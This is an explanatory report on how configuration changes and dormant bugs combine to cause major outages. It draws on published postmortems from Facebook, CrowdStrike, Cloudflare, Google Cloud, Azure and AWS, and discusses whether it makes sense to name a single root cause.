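| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services | Wrong, clashing, missing or inadequate settings | Left out; number unpublished | 24.5% |
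| Bunschoten | Google reports that mention a root cause | Faulty or unintended configuration changes | Vague reports kept in the total (22%) | 17% |
| Aldea | Detailed reports from many companies | Incidents that began with a configuration change | Short reports left out; "other" causes kept | 11% |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Problems that software users reported | Problems that new settings solved, excluding bugs | Unresolved cases left out | No share of outages |
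| Donnellan and colleagues, networks | Operators with a significant network outage | Failures of configuration or change management | "Don't know" left out | 41% of respondents |
| Donnellan and colleagues, IT systems | Operators with a significant system or software outage | Problems of configuration or change management | "Don't know" left out | 51% of respondents |

Results that are clearly shares of incidents put configuration's share between 11% and 24.5%, or up to 31% if Google's triggers are included. Estimates are often about a sixth, as in Bunschoten's 17% and Facebook's 16%. The two highest results in the table appear to exceed half, but they are weaker evidence: Uptime's 51% is a share of respondents, and Talluri and colleagues give no number for their "majority".

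Much of the remaining spread could come from how the studies counted incidents. In Bunschoten's sample, the 44 configuration errors are 17% of all 258 reports and 22% of the 202 with a clear cause. Counting only the causes that usually involve a change, as Zhao and colleagues did, would leave 107 incidents (code defects, configuration errors and incompatible versions) and raise configuration's share to 41%. If the language model had also misfiled ten configuration rollouts as code defects, correcting the mistake would bring the share to just over half.

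## The Facebook outage of 2021 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

Most of these counts give each outage a single cause, so they can't show how a change combines with existing weaknesses. Detailed accounts exist for two of the best-known outages. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable worldwide for about six hours. On July 19, 2024, new detection rules from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Both companies published explanations, which outsiders could partly check against their own measurements.

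### The backbone, DNS and BGP

When someone opens Facebook's app, it sends a request first to a small facility nearby and then to a large data center that stores the posts and messages. Facebook's backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable, connects the two. Routers direct the traffic.

To connect to Facebook, a phone first needs the numerical address for facebook.com, which it gets through the Domain Name System (DNS). The phone usually sends its request to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many users, and the resolver queries the name servers of the company that owns the name. Facebook ran its own name servers in its smaller facilities.

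The resolver also needs a route to those name servers. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. When Facebook announces a route to a block of its addresses, neighboring networks pass the announcement on, and routers around the world use it to direct traffic to that block. If Facebook withdraws the route, those routers remove it from their routing tables, and any name servers in the block become unreachable even if they are still working.

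### From one command to a global outage

Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router. According to Facebook, the outage began during this routine maintenance, with a command meant to assess available backbone capacity. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone, cutting the data centers off from each other and from the internet. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug in the tool let it through.

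Facebook hasn't explained how a command for assessing capacity could cut connections, or what the bug was. When a reporter asked about the audit tool for *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, a spokesman had nothing to add to the company's blog post. In a later talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, Meta engineer Richard (2022) attributes the outage to configuration changes that came from maintenance commands. Engineers drain a router by moving traffic off it so that they can work on it. This is safe for one router because the others can carry its traffic, but it can't work for all of them at once. Judging by the talk's title, the command may have applied an ordinary maintenance step to the whole network.

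The name servers then made the outage worse. Facebook had programmed them to withdraw their BGP routes if they couldn't reach the data centers, since this suggested a bad network connection. The rule makes sense when one facility loses its connection, because users can still reach name servers elsewhere. But this time every facility lost its connection at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes. They were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them.

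*Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021) supports this order of events with outside measurements from the monitoring company ThousandEyes. At about 15:39 UTC, Facebook withdrew routes to hundreds of address blocks and announced most of them again almost immediately. In one internet provider's records, Facebook had 309 routes at noon and 259 at 16:00. All but one of the missing routes led to name servers. About five-sixths of Facebook's routes were still in place during the outage, but they were of little use to people whose devices couldn't look up an address.

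Two of Medina's other observations suggest that the trouble went beyond DNS. Her company's tests recorded errors in reaching Facebook just before the name servers disappeared and again after they came back. One broad route covering two of the four name servers stayed up throughout, but traffic on it stopped at the edge of Facebook's network. A broken backbone would have this effect, although Medina notes that the route may never have been set up to carry this traffic.

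Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS resolver, first suspected a fault in their own service. Martinho and Strickx describe the DNS failure as the first symptom they saw of a larger problem in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. As apps and users kept retrying, resolvers received 30 times their usual number of queries.

The backbone failure therefore caused the BGP withdrawal, which in turn caused the DNS failure. Some accounts still name the outage after its symptoms. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review, lists it as a "DNS Table Update Failure", although nobody had updated a DNS table and the same passage goes on to describe the maintenance command. Anyone who classified outages by such headings would miss the connection with maintenance.

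Whether the trigger counts as a configuration change is less clear. On the day of the outage, Facebook (2021) blamed "configuration changes on the backbone routers" and called a faulty configuration change the root cause. The next day's account described a command and a bug in the audit tool. The two statements are compatible if the command changed the routers' settings, as Richard's summary implies. Under a broad definition of configuration, this was a configuration outage. Under a stricter one, it might count as maintenance or operator error, since the engineers meant to assess capacity, not to change how the network behaved. In either case, the command was the trigger, and the root causes include the bug in the audit tool and a design that let one command reach the whole backbone.

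### Repairing a network without a network

Facebook's engineers couldn't simply reverse the change. Their normal connection to the data centers was down, and so was the out-of-band network, a separate connection for use when the main one fails. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. *Software is infrastructure* reports that employees also lost access to email and that their security badges stopped working.

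Facebook had to send people to its data centers. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had chosen routers and other hardware that are difficult to modify even with physical access, so it took extra time to get people inside and working on the machines. Facebook acknowledged that its security measures had slowed the recovery, but considered better everyday protection worth a slower response to a rare failure.

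Medina points out that Amazon keeps the records for amazon.com with two outside companies, so that one can fail without taking the site offline. Switching to an outside DNS provider during the outage would not have helped Facebook quickly, because other servers could store the list of its name servers for up to two days, and some users would have continued to contact the old ones. Even an instant switch would have achieved little while the backbone was down, because users would have received the address of a facility that couldn't reach the data centers.

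Restarting also carried risks. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practiced for this in drills called "storms", in which it takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but engineers had learned from the drills how to bring the load back gradually.

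Estimates of the Facebook outage's length depend on what counts as its end. Cloudflare's resolver could not resolve facebook.com from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC, or five and a half hours. Richard gives about six hours. Medina counts just over seven hours, ending at 22:45 UTC, when most users could reach the site again.

Two security experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM criticized the network's design more than the bug. Johnny Young argued that if a single command could take down the global network, an intruder could do the same. Fred Cohen called Facebook negligent and said that because all tools have bugs, a company needs more than one safeguard against an action with such large consequences. Both were judging from a short public account that may have left out other protections, but it describes no second check between the command and the backbone, so their objection to relying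 on one tool seems fair.

### How CrowdStrike's rules reach a computer

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on customers' computers to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see nearly everything that happens on the computer and is harder for attackers to disable.

CrowdStrike updates its sensor in two ways. It occasionally releases new code, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out new detection rules. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing, CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these rule updates a day, each to all customers in one session.

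CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the parts involved in the outage:

- A template lists the fields that a rule can test. It is part of the sensor's code. The template in this case covered named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other and which attackers can abuse.
- A rule gives a pattern for each field in the template. A wildcard is a pattern that accepts any value.
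- Channel File 291 carried the rules for this template to customers' computers, which saved it to disk.
- The validator, which runs on CrowdStrike's own systems, checks each rule against a written definition of the template before release.
- The interpreter is the part of the sensor that reads the rules and compares them with activity on the computer.

The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code gave the interpreter only 20 values. All the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the interpreter didn't need a 21st value to evaluate them.

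A smaller version shows why this was dangerous. Suppose a template defines three fields, but the sensor supplies values for only the first two. A web browser then opens a pipe named "updates":

| | Pipe name | Program | User account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the sensor | updates | browser | (missing) |
| Rule A | anything | browser | anything |
| Rule B | anything | browser | guest |

The validator approves both rules because each has three patterns, one for each field in the definition. Rule A works because its third pattern accepts anything, so the interpreter doesn't look for a third value. But Rule B makes the interpreter check whether the third value is "guest". The list has only two values, so the interpreter reads whatever comes next in memory, an error called an out-of-bounds read.

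In the real sensor, each entry in the list was the memory address of a piece of text. An unrelated number followed the 20 valid addresses, and the interpreter treated it as the 21st. The number passed the code's check that the address wasn't empty, but it didn't point to valid memory, so Windows crashed when the interpreter tried to read from it.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) examined customer crash reports and found the same out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's kernel software. Microsoft didn't trace how the rule file led to the faulty read, so the explanation involving 20 and 21 values rests on CrowdStrike's own analysis. CrowdStrike's earlier post, *Technical Details*, ruled out null bytes (zeros) in the file as the cause of the crash.

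An ordinary program that made this mistake would probably have closed without affecting the rest of the computer. Microsoft explains that kernel code can't fail and restart this way, so it needs especially thorough testing.

### Why the tests missed the gap

CrowdStrike released the new template on February 28, 2024, as part of version 7.11 of the sensor. The template's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. On March 5, the template passed a stress test, and the company released the first rule that used it. The company released three more in April, and all four worked.

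On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) cites the stress test in March, the company's trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules as the reasons for the release.

These reasons were weaker than they looked, because none of them could reveal the missing value. The stress test and the earlier rules had never required the interpreter to read it. The validator checked the new pattern, but only against a definition that wrongly specified 21 values. More successful rules with a wildcard in that field would not have shown that the field was safe to use.

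At the hearing, several members of Congress asked whether someone had skipped a step. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that staff had followed the process and that the validator had approved the file. The validator had been in use for over a decade, and he knew of no earlier failure of this kind. He compared the faulty rule to moving a chess piece to a square that doesn't exist. This comparison places the fault in the rule, but the rule used an input that the definition included and the sensor's code did not supply.

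### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the new rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27, 78 minutes later. They affected Windows computers that had version 7.11 or later of the sensor and received the update during that period. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. The release began just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so many American office computers were presumably turned off and did not receive the update.

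Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Crash reports alone would give a lower figure, because Microsoft collects only a sample of them from customers who agree to share them.

The damage was out of all proportion to the "less than 1%" figure because so many essential services used CrowdStrike. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries and some emergency call centers stopped working. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage had cost $5.4 billion and affected a quarter of the Fortune 500.

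Withdrawing the rules protected computers that hadn't yet received them, but it didn't repair the others, because the bad file was already on their disks and the sensor loads early each time Windows starts. In *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike told customers to restart each computer to give it a chance to download the corrected file. If it crashed again first, someone had to start it in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and then, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, delete the faulty file. United Airlines was still warning of delays the day after the outage began.

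This took a few minutes on one computer but was a lot of work for a company with thousands. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said that rural areas could have waited days for the right technician. CrowdStrike later offered a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, and on July 22 it introduced a method that didn't require anyone to be at the computer. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to help customers recover (Microsoft, 2024).

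The update was live for 78 minutes, but recovery took a little over ten days. By the evening of July 29, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was almost complete.

### "Configuration data; it is not code"

CrowdStrike says in its root cause analysis that its rule content "is configuration data; it is not code". This is accurate by the usual definition, since the company could change the rules without changing the sensor's code. In a glossary, CrowdStrike (2024) calls channel files "dynamic configuration files" but also compares them to instruction manuals for the sensor.

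CrowdStrike used the distinction between code and configuration to decide how carefully to release a change. New sensor code went out in stages, and customers could delay it, but new rules went to all customers at once, including those who kept the sensor a version behind. Meyers told Congress that the rules had not been treated as code "because they were strictly configuration information".

But the rules could affect a computer as severely as code. The interpreter ran in the kernel, and a rule in the file determined which entry in the list the interpreter would read. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of the sensor with the rule files current at the time, so the July rules ran in the kernel without having gone through those tests. Swalwell argued that CrowdStrike should test any update rigorously "even if it is P-code", a term for instructions that another program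 interprets. Meyers said CrowdStrike now treats rule updates as code, which he didn't believe was standard in the industry.

The company's six findings also show how little of the problem lay in the new rule itself:

| Finding | Area | CrowdStrike's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The build process didn't compare the number of fields in the template with the number of values in the code | Code | Check the numbers at every build |
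| 2. The interpreter didn't check the length of the list before reading from it | Code | Add the check and supply the missing value |
| 3. Tests of the template always used a wildcard in the 21st field | Testing | Test every field with a specific pattern |
| 4. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | Testing | Reject rules that need more values than the sensor supplies |
| 5. Stress tests covered only one sample rule for each template | Testing | Test every new rule before release |
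| 6. New rules didn't go out in stages | Release | Start with a small group, and let customers choose when to receive rules |

The fourth finding could also count as a code error, but in a tool that checks rules rather than in the sensor. None of the six findings involves a typing mistake or a badly chosen pattern. The same rule should have worked normally once CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values.

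CrowdStrike's preliminary review attributed the crash to "problematic content data" that passed the validator because of a bug. Two weeks later, the full analysis put more emphasis on the mismatch in the sensor's code. Someone classifying the outage might call it a configuration error after reading the first report, but might call it a software bug after reading the second. Facebook's 2015 count would have included it as a valid change that exposed a bug, while Liu, Zhou and colleagues would have left it out.

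Fixing any one of the first five problems would probably have prevented the crashes. For example, the extra check in the interpreter would have stopped it from reading past the end of the list, whatever the rule contained. Releasing the rules in stages would still have crashed the first computers to receive them, but CrowdStrike could then have stopped the release. Representative Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, thought staged release alone would have prevented what happened, which is roughly true of the worldwide outage.

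### What the two failures have in common

Both companies had an automatic check for dangerous changes, and both checks failed. Facebook's audit tool had a bug that the company hasn't described. CrowdStrike's validator compared the rule with a faulty description of the sensor. Correcting that description would have fixed this case, but other descriptions could also be wrong. Running each rule in the actual interpreter is a better test because it doesn't depend on an accurate description.

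Both changes also affected almost everything they could reach. Facebook's command cut every link in the backbone, and CrowdStrike's rules went to every suitable computer that was online. This fits the idea that configuration outages tend to be large, but these two are famous because of their size, so they can't show how large a typical one is. Both would probably count as configuration changes in a survey that classifies outages by trigger, but as software bugs in one that classifies them by root cause.

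These outages lasted so long because they disabled the usual means of repair. Facebook's repairs depended on the network that had failed, and CrowdStrike could deliver a corrected file only to computers that stayed on long enough to download it. Facebook's outage ended sooner, probably because its own staff could restore the backbone from a limited number of sites, while CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of separate machines.

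Medina compares Facebook's outage with one at Google in 2019. Google's engineers couldn't quickly restore the network's control software because their access to it depended on the same network. The Google outage is probably the one that dominated Liu and colleagues' figures.

Google's advice that a change should revert automatically if operators lose control applies to both cases. A router could return to its earlier settings unless an engineer confirmed the new ones within a few minutes. A sensor could detect that the computer had crashed soon after receiving new rules and return to its last known good configuration. Neither company describes having had such a mechanism. The idea wasn't new to the security industry. Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. It then built a way to automatically return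 a computer to a working state, started releasing updates in stages and moved code out of the kernel.

Code releases can disable repair tools too. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at Meta that began with a bug in a new version of a job scheduler. The bug made the scheduler stop programs that should have kept running, including a storage system it needed. The scheduler then failed, so engineers couldn't use it to restore the old version. But Meta had released the new version in stages, so only one data center was affected, and engineers sent its users elsewhere. Most of those users experienced only a short outage. The engineers then restarted the scheduler with separate recovery tools that didn't depend on it, and turned off the faulty code. Because the team rarely needs these tools in a real emergency, it now holds regular, mandatory drills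 in using them.

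## The Cloudflare, Google Cloud and Azure outages of 2025 and 2026

Between June 2025 and February 2026, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, AWS and Cloudflare all had outages that disrupted many other companies' services, and all four published accounts of what went wrong. Cloudflare's three outages are the easiest to compare because they happened within about three months and the company described each in similar detail.

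Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. A request for a customer's page goes through a proxy, a program that screens the request for attacks, applies the customer's settings and then fetches the page. If the proxy fails, visitors see an error page even though the website itself still works.

### November 18, 2025: a file that grew too large

Bot Management, one part of the proxy, uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a request is to come from an automated program. The model bases its estimate on about 60 traits, or features, of the request. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's systems rebuild the file that lists these features and send it to every server, so that the model can keep up with new bots.

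At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database behind that file. According to Cloudflare (2025), they wanted finer control over each user's access, so that one user's bad query couldn't affect everybody else's. As a side effect, users could now see the columns of an underlying set of tables as well as the main set. The program that built the feature file queried a table's columns without specifying which set to use. It had always received one copy of each column, but now it got duplicates and wrote them all into the file.

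To save time, the proxy reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The new file went over this limit, and the code that loaded it didn't handle the resulting error, so the proxy crashed. (The published numbers don't quite fit together. Doubling 60 gives 120, which is well under 200, so the number of features must have more than tripled. Cloudflare says only that the rows more than doubled.)

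The engineers were rolling out the permission change to one part of the database at a time. This is normally safer, but here it made the fault harder to diagnose. A rebuild produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Each new file, good or bad, spread rapidly to the whole network, so Cloudflare's service failed, recovered and failed again.

Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so the responders suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently seen a series of very large attacks. Its public status page, which is hosted outside Cloudflare's network, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both.

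Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. The responders became confident that the feature file was the trigger at 13:37, a little over two hours after the first errors. They stopped the rebuilds at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had replaced the file with an older version and most traffic was flowing again. During the outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that had also failed.

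This outage involved two kinds of change that are hard to classify, a change to access permissions and an automatically generated feature file that nobody had edited by hand.

### December 5, 2025: a switch that turned off a test tool

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's proxy holds part of each request in memory to look for attacks, and engineers began raising the amount from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

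Cloudflare's engineers disabled a rule with a killswitch, a control for quickly turning off rules that misbehave. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the engineers followed the standard procedure. But the killswitch relied on a configuration system that sent changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout.

A firewall rule can have the action "execute", which makes the proxy run a second set of rules. The test tool used a rule of this kind, and nobody had ever used the killswitch on one. With the killswitch on, the proxy correctly skipped the rule. But because the rule's action was "execute", a later step tried to read the results of the second set, which had never run. The code didn't handle missing results, so the proxy returned an error to the visitor instead of the page.

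The bug had been in the code for years. It affected websites that used both the older of Cloudflare's two proxies and the company's standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged "a serious gap" between how the company released software and how it released configuration. A new build had to pass several gates before serving traffic worldwide. It went first to employees, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could reverse the release automatically if it detected a problem. Configuration had no such gates, and a customer's new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concedes that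 this speed, though often useful, is "rarely necessary".

This admission supports a guess made in 2021 by Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, that companies build gradual rollout for code before they build it for configuration. In 2024, CrowdStrike also had gradual rollout for code but not for configuration.

### February 20, 2026: an outage caused by the repairs

Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to other networks through BGP. When a customer wanted to remove a block, a Cloudflare employee had to do it by hand. As part of the repair program that followed the first two outages, engineers wrote a task to regularly find and remove blocks awaiting deletion.

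*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reproduces the faulty lines of code. The task sent a request containing the label "pending_delete" with no value. The server limited its results to blocks awaiting deletion only if the label had a value. Because the label was empty, the server returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks. At that pace, it would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. Some customers restored their service by re-announcing their addresses from Cloudflare's control panel. About 300 blocks took longer to restore because the servers had also lost the settings linking those blocks to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to resend the settings to every server.

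Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take, but not what would happen if the task changed customers' data by itself. The data in its test environment also wasn't realistic enough to reveal the problem.

This was a code release according to Tuber and Trumic's timeline, although they call it a configuration change. Engineers merged the faulty code on February 5, and its release finished at 17:46 on February 20, ten minutes before the first withdrawals. In Google's trigger table, it would probably fall under binary pushes. The configuration label makes sense only if it refers to the code's effect, which was to change address data that the network applies immediately.

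### Google Cloud: a policy with blank fields

Google Cloud failed on June 12, 2025, because of code that had been running for two weeks without causing problems. The code was part of Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service has permission and is within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

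On May 29, Google released a version of Service Control with additional quota checks, installing it one region at a time. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did during the rollout, so the staged release never tested the code on live traffic.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, 2025, a policy with blank fields was added to Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a missing value and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

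Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the new code's emergency off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. But in one of the largest regions, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they needed, so full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some other Google products took longer to recover. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives Google's official end time as 6:18 p.m., about seven and a half hours after the start.

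Sources described the cause of the outage in at least three ways. On the day, matthewnichols (2025), a community manager on Google's security forum, blamed "an incorrect change to our API endpoints", the addresses at which programs reach Google's services. The full report focuses more on the code, which had no error handling and no feature flag. According to Google, a flag would have exposed the problem in a test environment. Cloudflare, which also had an outage that day, blamed "a third-party vendor failure" in a statement quoted by CRN.

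### Azure Front Door: a crash that came after the checks

Microsoft's Azure Front Door does a similar job to Cloudflare's network. Unlike Cloudflare, it already released customers' configuration changes in stages, with automatic health checks between stages, but it still had two outages in October 2025. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain why the checks didn't prevent either outage.

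On October 7, a bug in the software that processes customers' settings produced data that some servers couldn't handle. The safety system blocked the data. Two days later, engineers bypassed that system while cleaning up the data by hand, and servers crashed, mainly in Europe and Africa.

In the more serious outage, on October 29, a sequence of configuration changes passed through two different versions of the processing software and again produced incompatible data, this time without a bypass. Each server loaded the data, reported that it was healthy and postponed deleting the old data. This cleanup relied on a count of the processes still using the old data, and a bug in the counting made the server crash. By then, the new data had passed every health check and reached the whole network, and the system had saved it as the last known good configuration.

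Recovery was slow because each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft then blocked customers from changing their settings until November 5 while it added safeguards.

Microsoft's first explanations differed from its December account. InfoQ (2025) quotes an early review that attributes the outage to "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (a tenant is a customer). The Stack quotes a statement that a software defect let the deployment "bypass safety validations". In the December account, the checks ran and passed because they finished too early to detect the crash. Preventing a bypass would require making the checks impossible to skip, whereas the December account implies that they need to wait for the slow part of the process.

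### AWS: a failure without a push

By contrast, the AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, began without anyone pushing a change. It started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the automation that keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for those records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

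The failure was a race condition. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the current plan, and then runs into long delays.
2. The Planner carries on producing plans. A second Enactor picks up plan 110 and applies it everywhere.
3. The first Enactor gets going again and writes plan 100 over plan 110. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
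4. The second Enactor deletes plans that are much older than its own. These include plan 100, which is now the live one.

Deleting the live plan left DynamoDB's main DNS record in that region empty, so programs couldn't find the database. The deletion also prevented the Enactors from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They did so in under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than 14, partly because the system for starting new virtual servers had fallen too far behind to catch up without help.

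This outage would fall under software in Google's root-cause table, but the trigger table has no obvious row for an unusually slow program. It could arguably still be classified as configuration, because a DNS plan is data that running programs read, and the outage began when the automation applied an old version of it.

### Later outages in 2026

In July 2026, maintenance caused an outage in Azure's West US region. Microsoft had begun repairing a single optical device when a bug in its blast-radius analysis expanded the job to every such device that carried traffic out of one data center. A safety check then approved the work because it assessed each device separately, not the effect of disconnecting them all, according to Microsoft's explanation, which Hochstein quotes in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). The automatic rollback failed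 because it needed the connection that had just gone down, much like Facebook's repair tools in 2021. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft’s Californian outage*, puts the disruption at five hours.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had an outage in August. Hochstein's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Surfing Complexity) discusses the company's explanation that a policy for automatically adding capacity monitored the load on a service but not on a helper program running beside it, and the helper reached its limit. The dormant fault was in the configuration itself, unlike in the other cases, where a configuration change exposed a dormant bug.

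Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes two more Azure outages in late September. On September 29, the release of an internal service in Sweden cleared that service's caches of recently used data at a busy time of day. The service had to request the data again, and traffic to the system that supplied it rose to about 20 times the normal level. Health checks restarted the overloaded copies of that system, which left fewer copies to handle the traffic. Azure OpenAI and related services in the region were unreliable for almost six hours, until engineers changed the health check's configuration.

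The next day's outage began when a temporary pause on operating-system updates for a group of network gateways expired and a large number of updates resumed within a short period. A change released earlier had made each gateway's requests slower to process, and the updates and slower requests together overwhelmed a shared control system. Some gateways temporarily lost their connections, but after failing to fetch their settings for about 30 minutes, they went back to a last known good configuration stored locally.

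None of these three Azure outages began with an ordinary configuration push. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), which includes a global Microsoft outage in November, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. It does not mention configuration, although configuration changes may have triggered some of the software bugs.

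### The change or the code

The six best-documented outages from June 2025 to February 2026 look quite different depending on which part of the story a classifier records:

| Outage | What set it off | Weakness already present |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New policy with blank fields | Quota code without error handling |
| AWS, October 2025 | Unusual delay in automation | Race condition |
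| Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025 | Sequence of configuration changes | Bugs in the processing software and the servers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Permission change that enlarged a file | Query that assumed one set of tables; unhandled error |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Killswitch for a test tool | Years-old bug in the older proxy |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Release of a new cleanup task | Address changes that took effect without staged checks |

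Four of the six outages began with a configuration change, if the term includes changes to permissions and policies. But someone classifying the outages by root cause could reasonably attribute all six to software. Depending on their method, researchers could therefore report that configuration caused two-thirds of these outages or none of them.

Only the configuration change explains why each service failed when it did, since Google's faulty code had done no harm for two weeks and Cloudflare's had done none for years. Responders also most need to find the change, because reversing it can end an outage before the bug is fixed. Cloudflare ended its December outage within a minute of starting to reverse the killswitch, and its programmers could fix the bug afterward. Companies can't find every dormant bug, but they can limit how quickly changes spread, which reduces the harm from unknown bugs.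 Cloudflare took this view when it called the speed of its configuration system the "core commonality" of its first two outages.

The case for blaming the code is that most of these changes were reasonable. Cloudflare's engineers turned off a tool they didn't need, using the killswitch designed for that purpose. The killswitch should have worked, and calling its use the cause of the outage implies that the engineers should have done something else. If the bug remains, another valid change may eventually trigger it. Better code could also have made the November change harmless. Cloudflare acknowledges that its proxy could have used default values when it couldn't read the feature file, or let traffic through when Bot Management failed. At worst, customers would have had less accurate bot detection for a few hours. The argument is weaker for Google, because the blank fields in its policy were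 themselves a mistake.

Cloudflare's December outage provides an unusually direct test, because the killswitch reached servers running two versions of the proxy and websites with different settings:

| | Site with the standard firewall rules | Site without them |
|---|---|---|
| Older proxy | Nearly every request failed | No effect |
| Newer proxy | No effect | No effect |

Replacing the old code, removing the rules or not using the killswitch would each have prevented the outage, so responsibility cannot be divided into percentages, such as 60% for the code and 40% for the configuration. The reverse happened in November, when the newer proxy returned errors and the older one kept serving pages. However, the older proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have blocked many real visitors as well.

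Long before these outages, Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012) argued that complex systems fail only when several causes combine, and that the idea of a single root cause is a fallacy.

### Hochstein's objection to root causes

Hochstein makes a similar argument, using configuration as his example, in Surfing Complexity's *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (2024). A reader had suggested that "a configuration system that makes mistakes easy" could be a root cause. Hochstein replies that people presumably use such a system all the time without causing an outage. Large services always contain many weaknesses like this one, and if each were enough to cause an outage, the services would never be up. Calling these weaknesses root causes therefore doesn't explain how the services usually keep working in spite of them, which is what most needs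 explaining.

This is a good objection to the view that a root cause is enough to produce a failure. It is weaker against Walcer's comparison with a gas leak, which already allows for a separate trigger.

Hochstein's second objection is that naming a root cause amounts to predicting which weakness will do the most harm in the future, since companies investigate outages to prevent the next one. In Surfing Complexity's *Labeling a root cause is predicting the future, poorly* (2025), he argues that nobody can make this prediction, and that investigators should record as many contributing factors as they can. Some readers disagreed. One said that even predictions that are often wrong can lead to lasting improvements. Another recommended ranking weaknesses by probability and impact, and updating the ranking as conditions change. Hochstein answered that companies would improve more by assuming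 that every outage will be a surprise and getting better at handling surprises.

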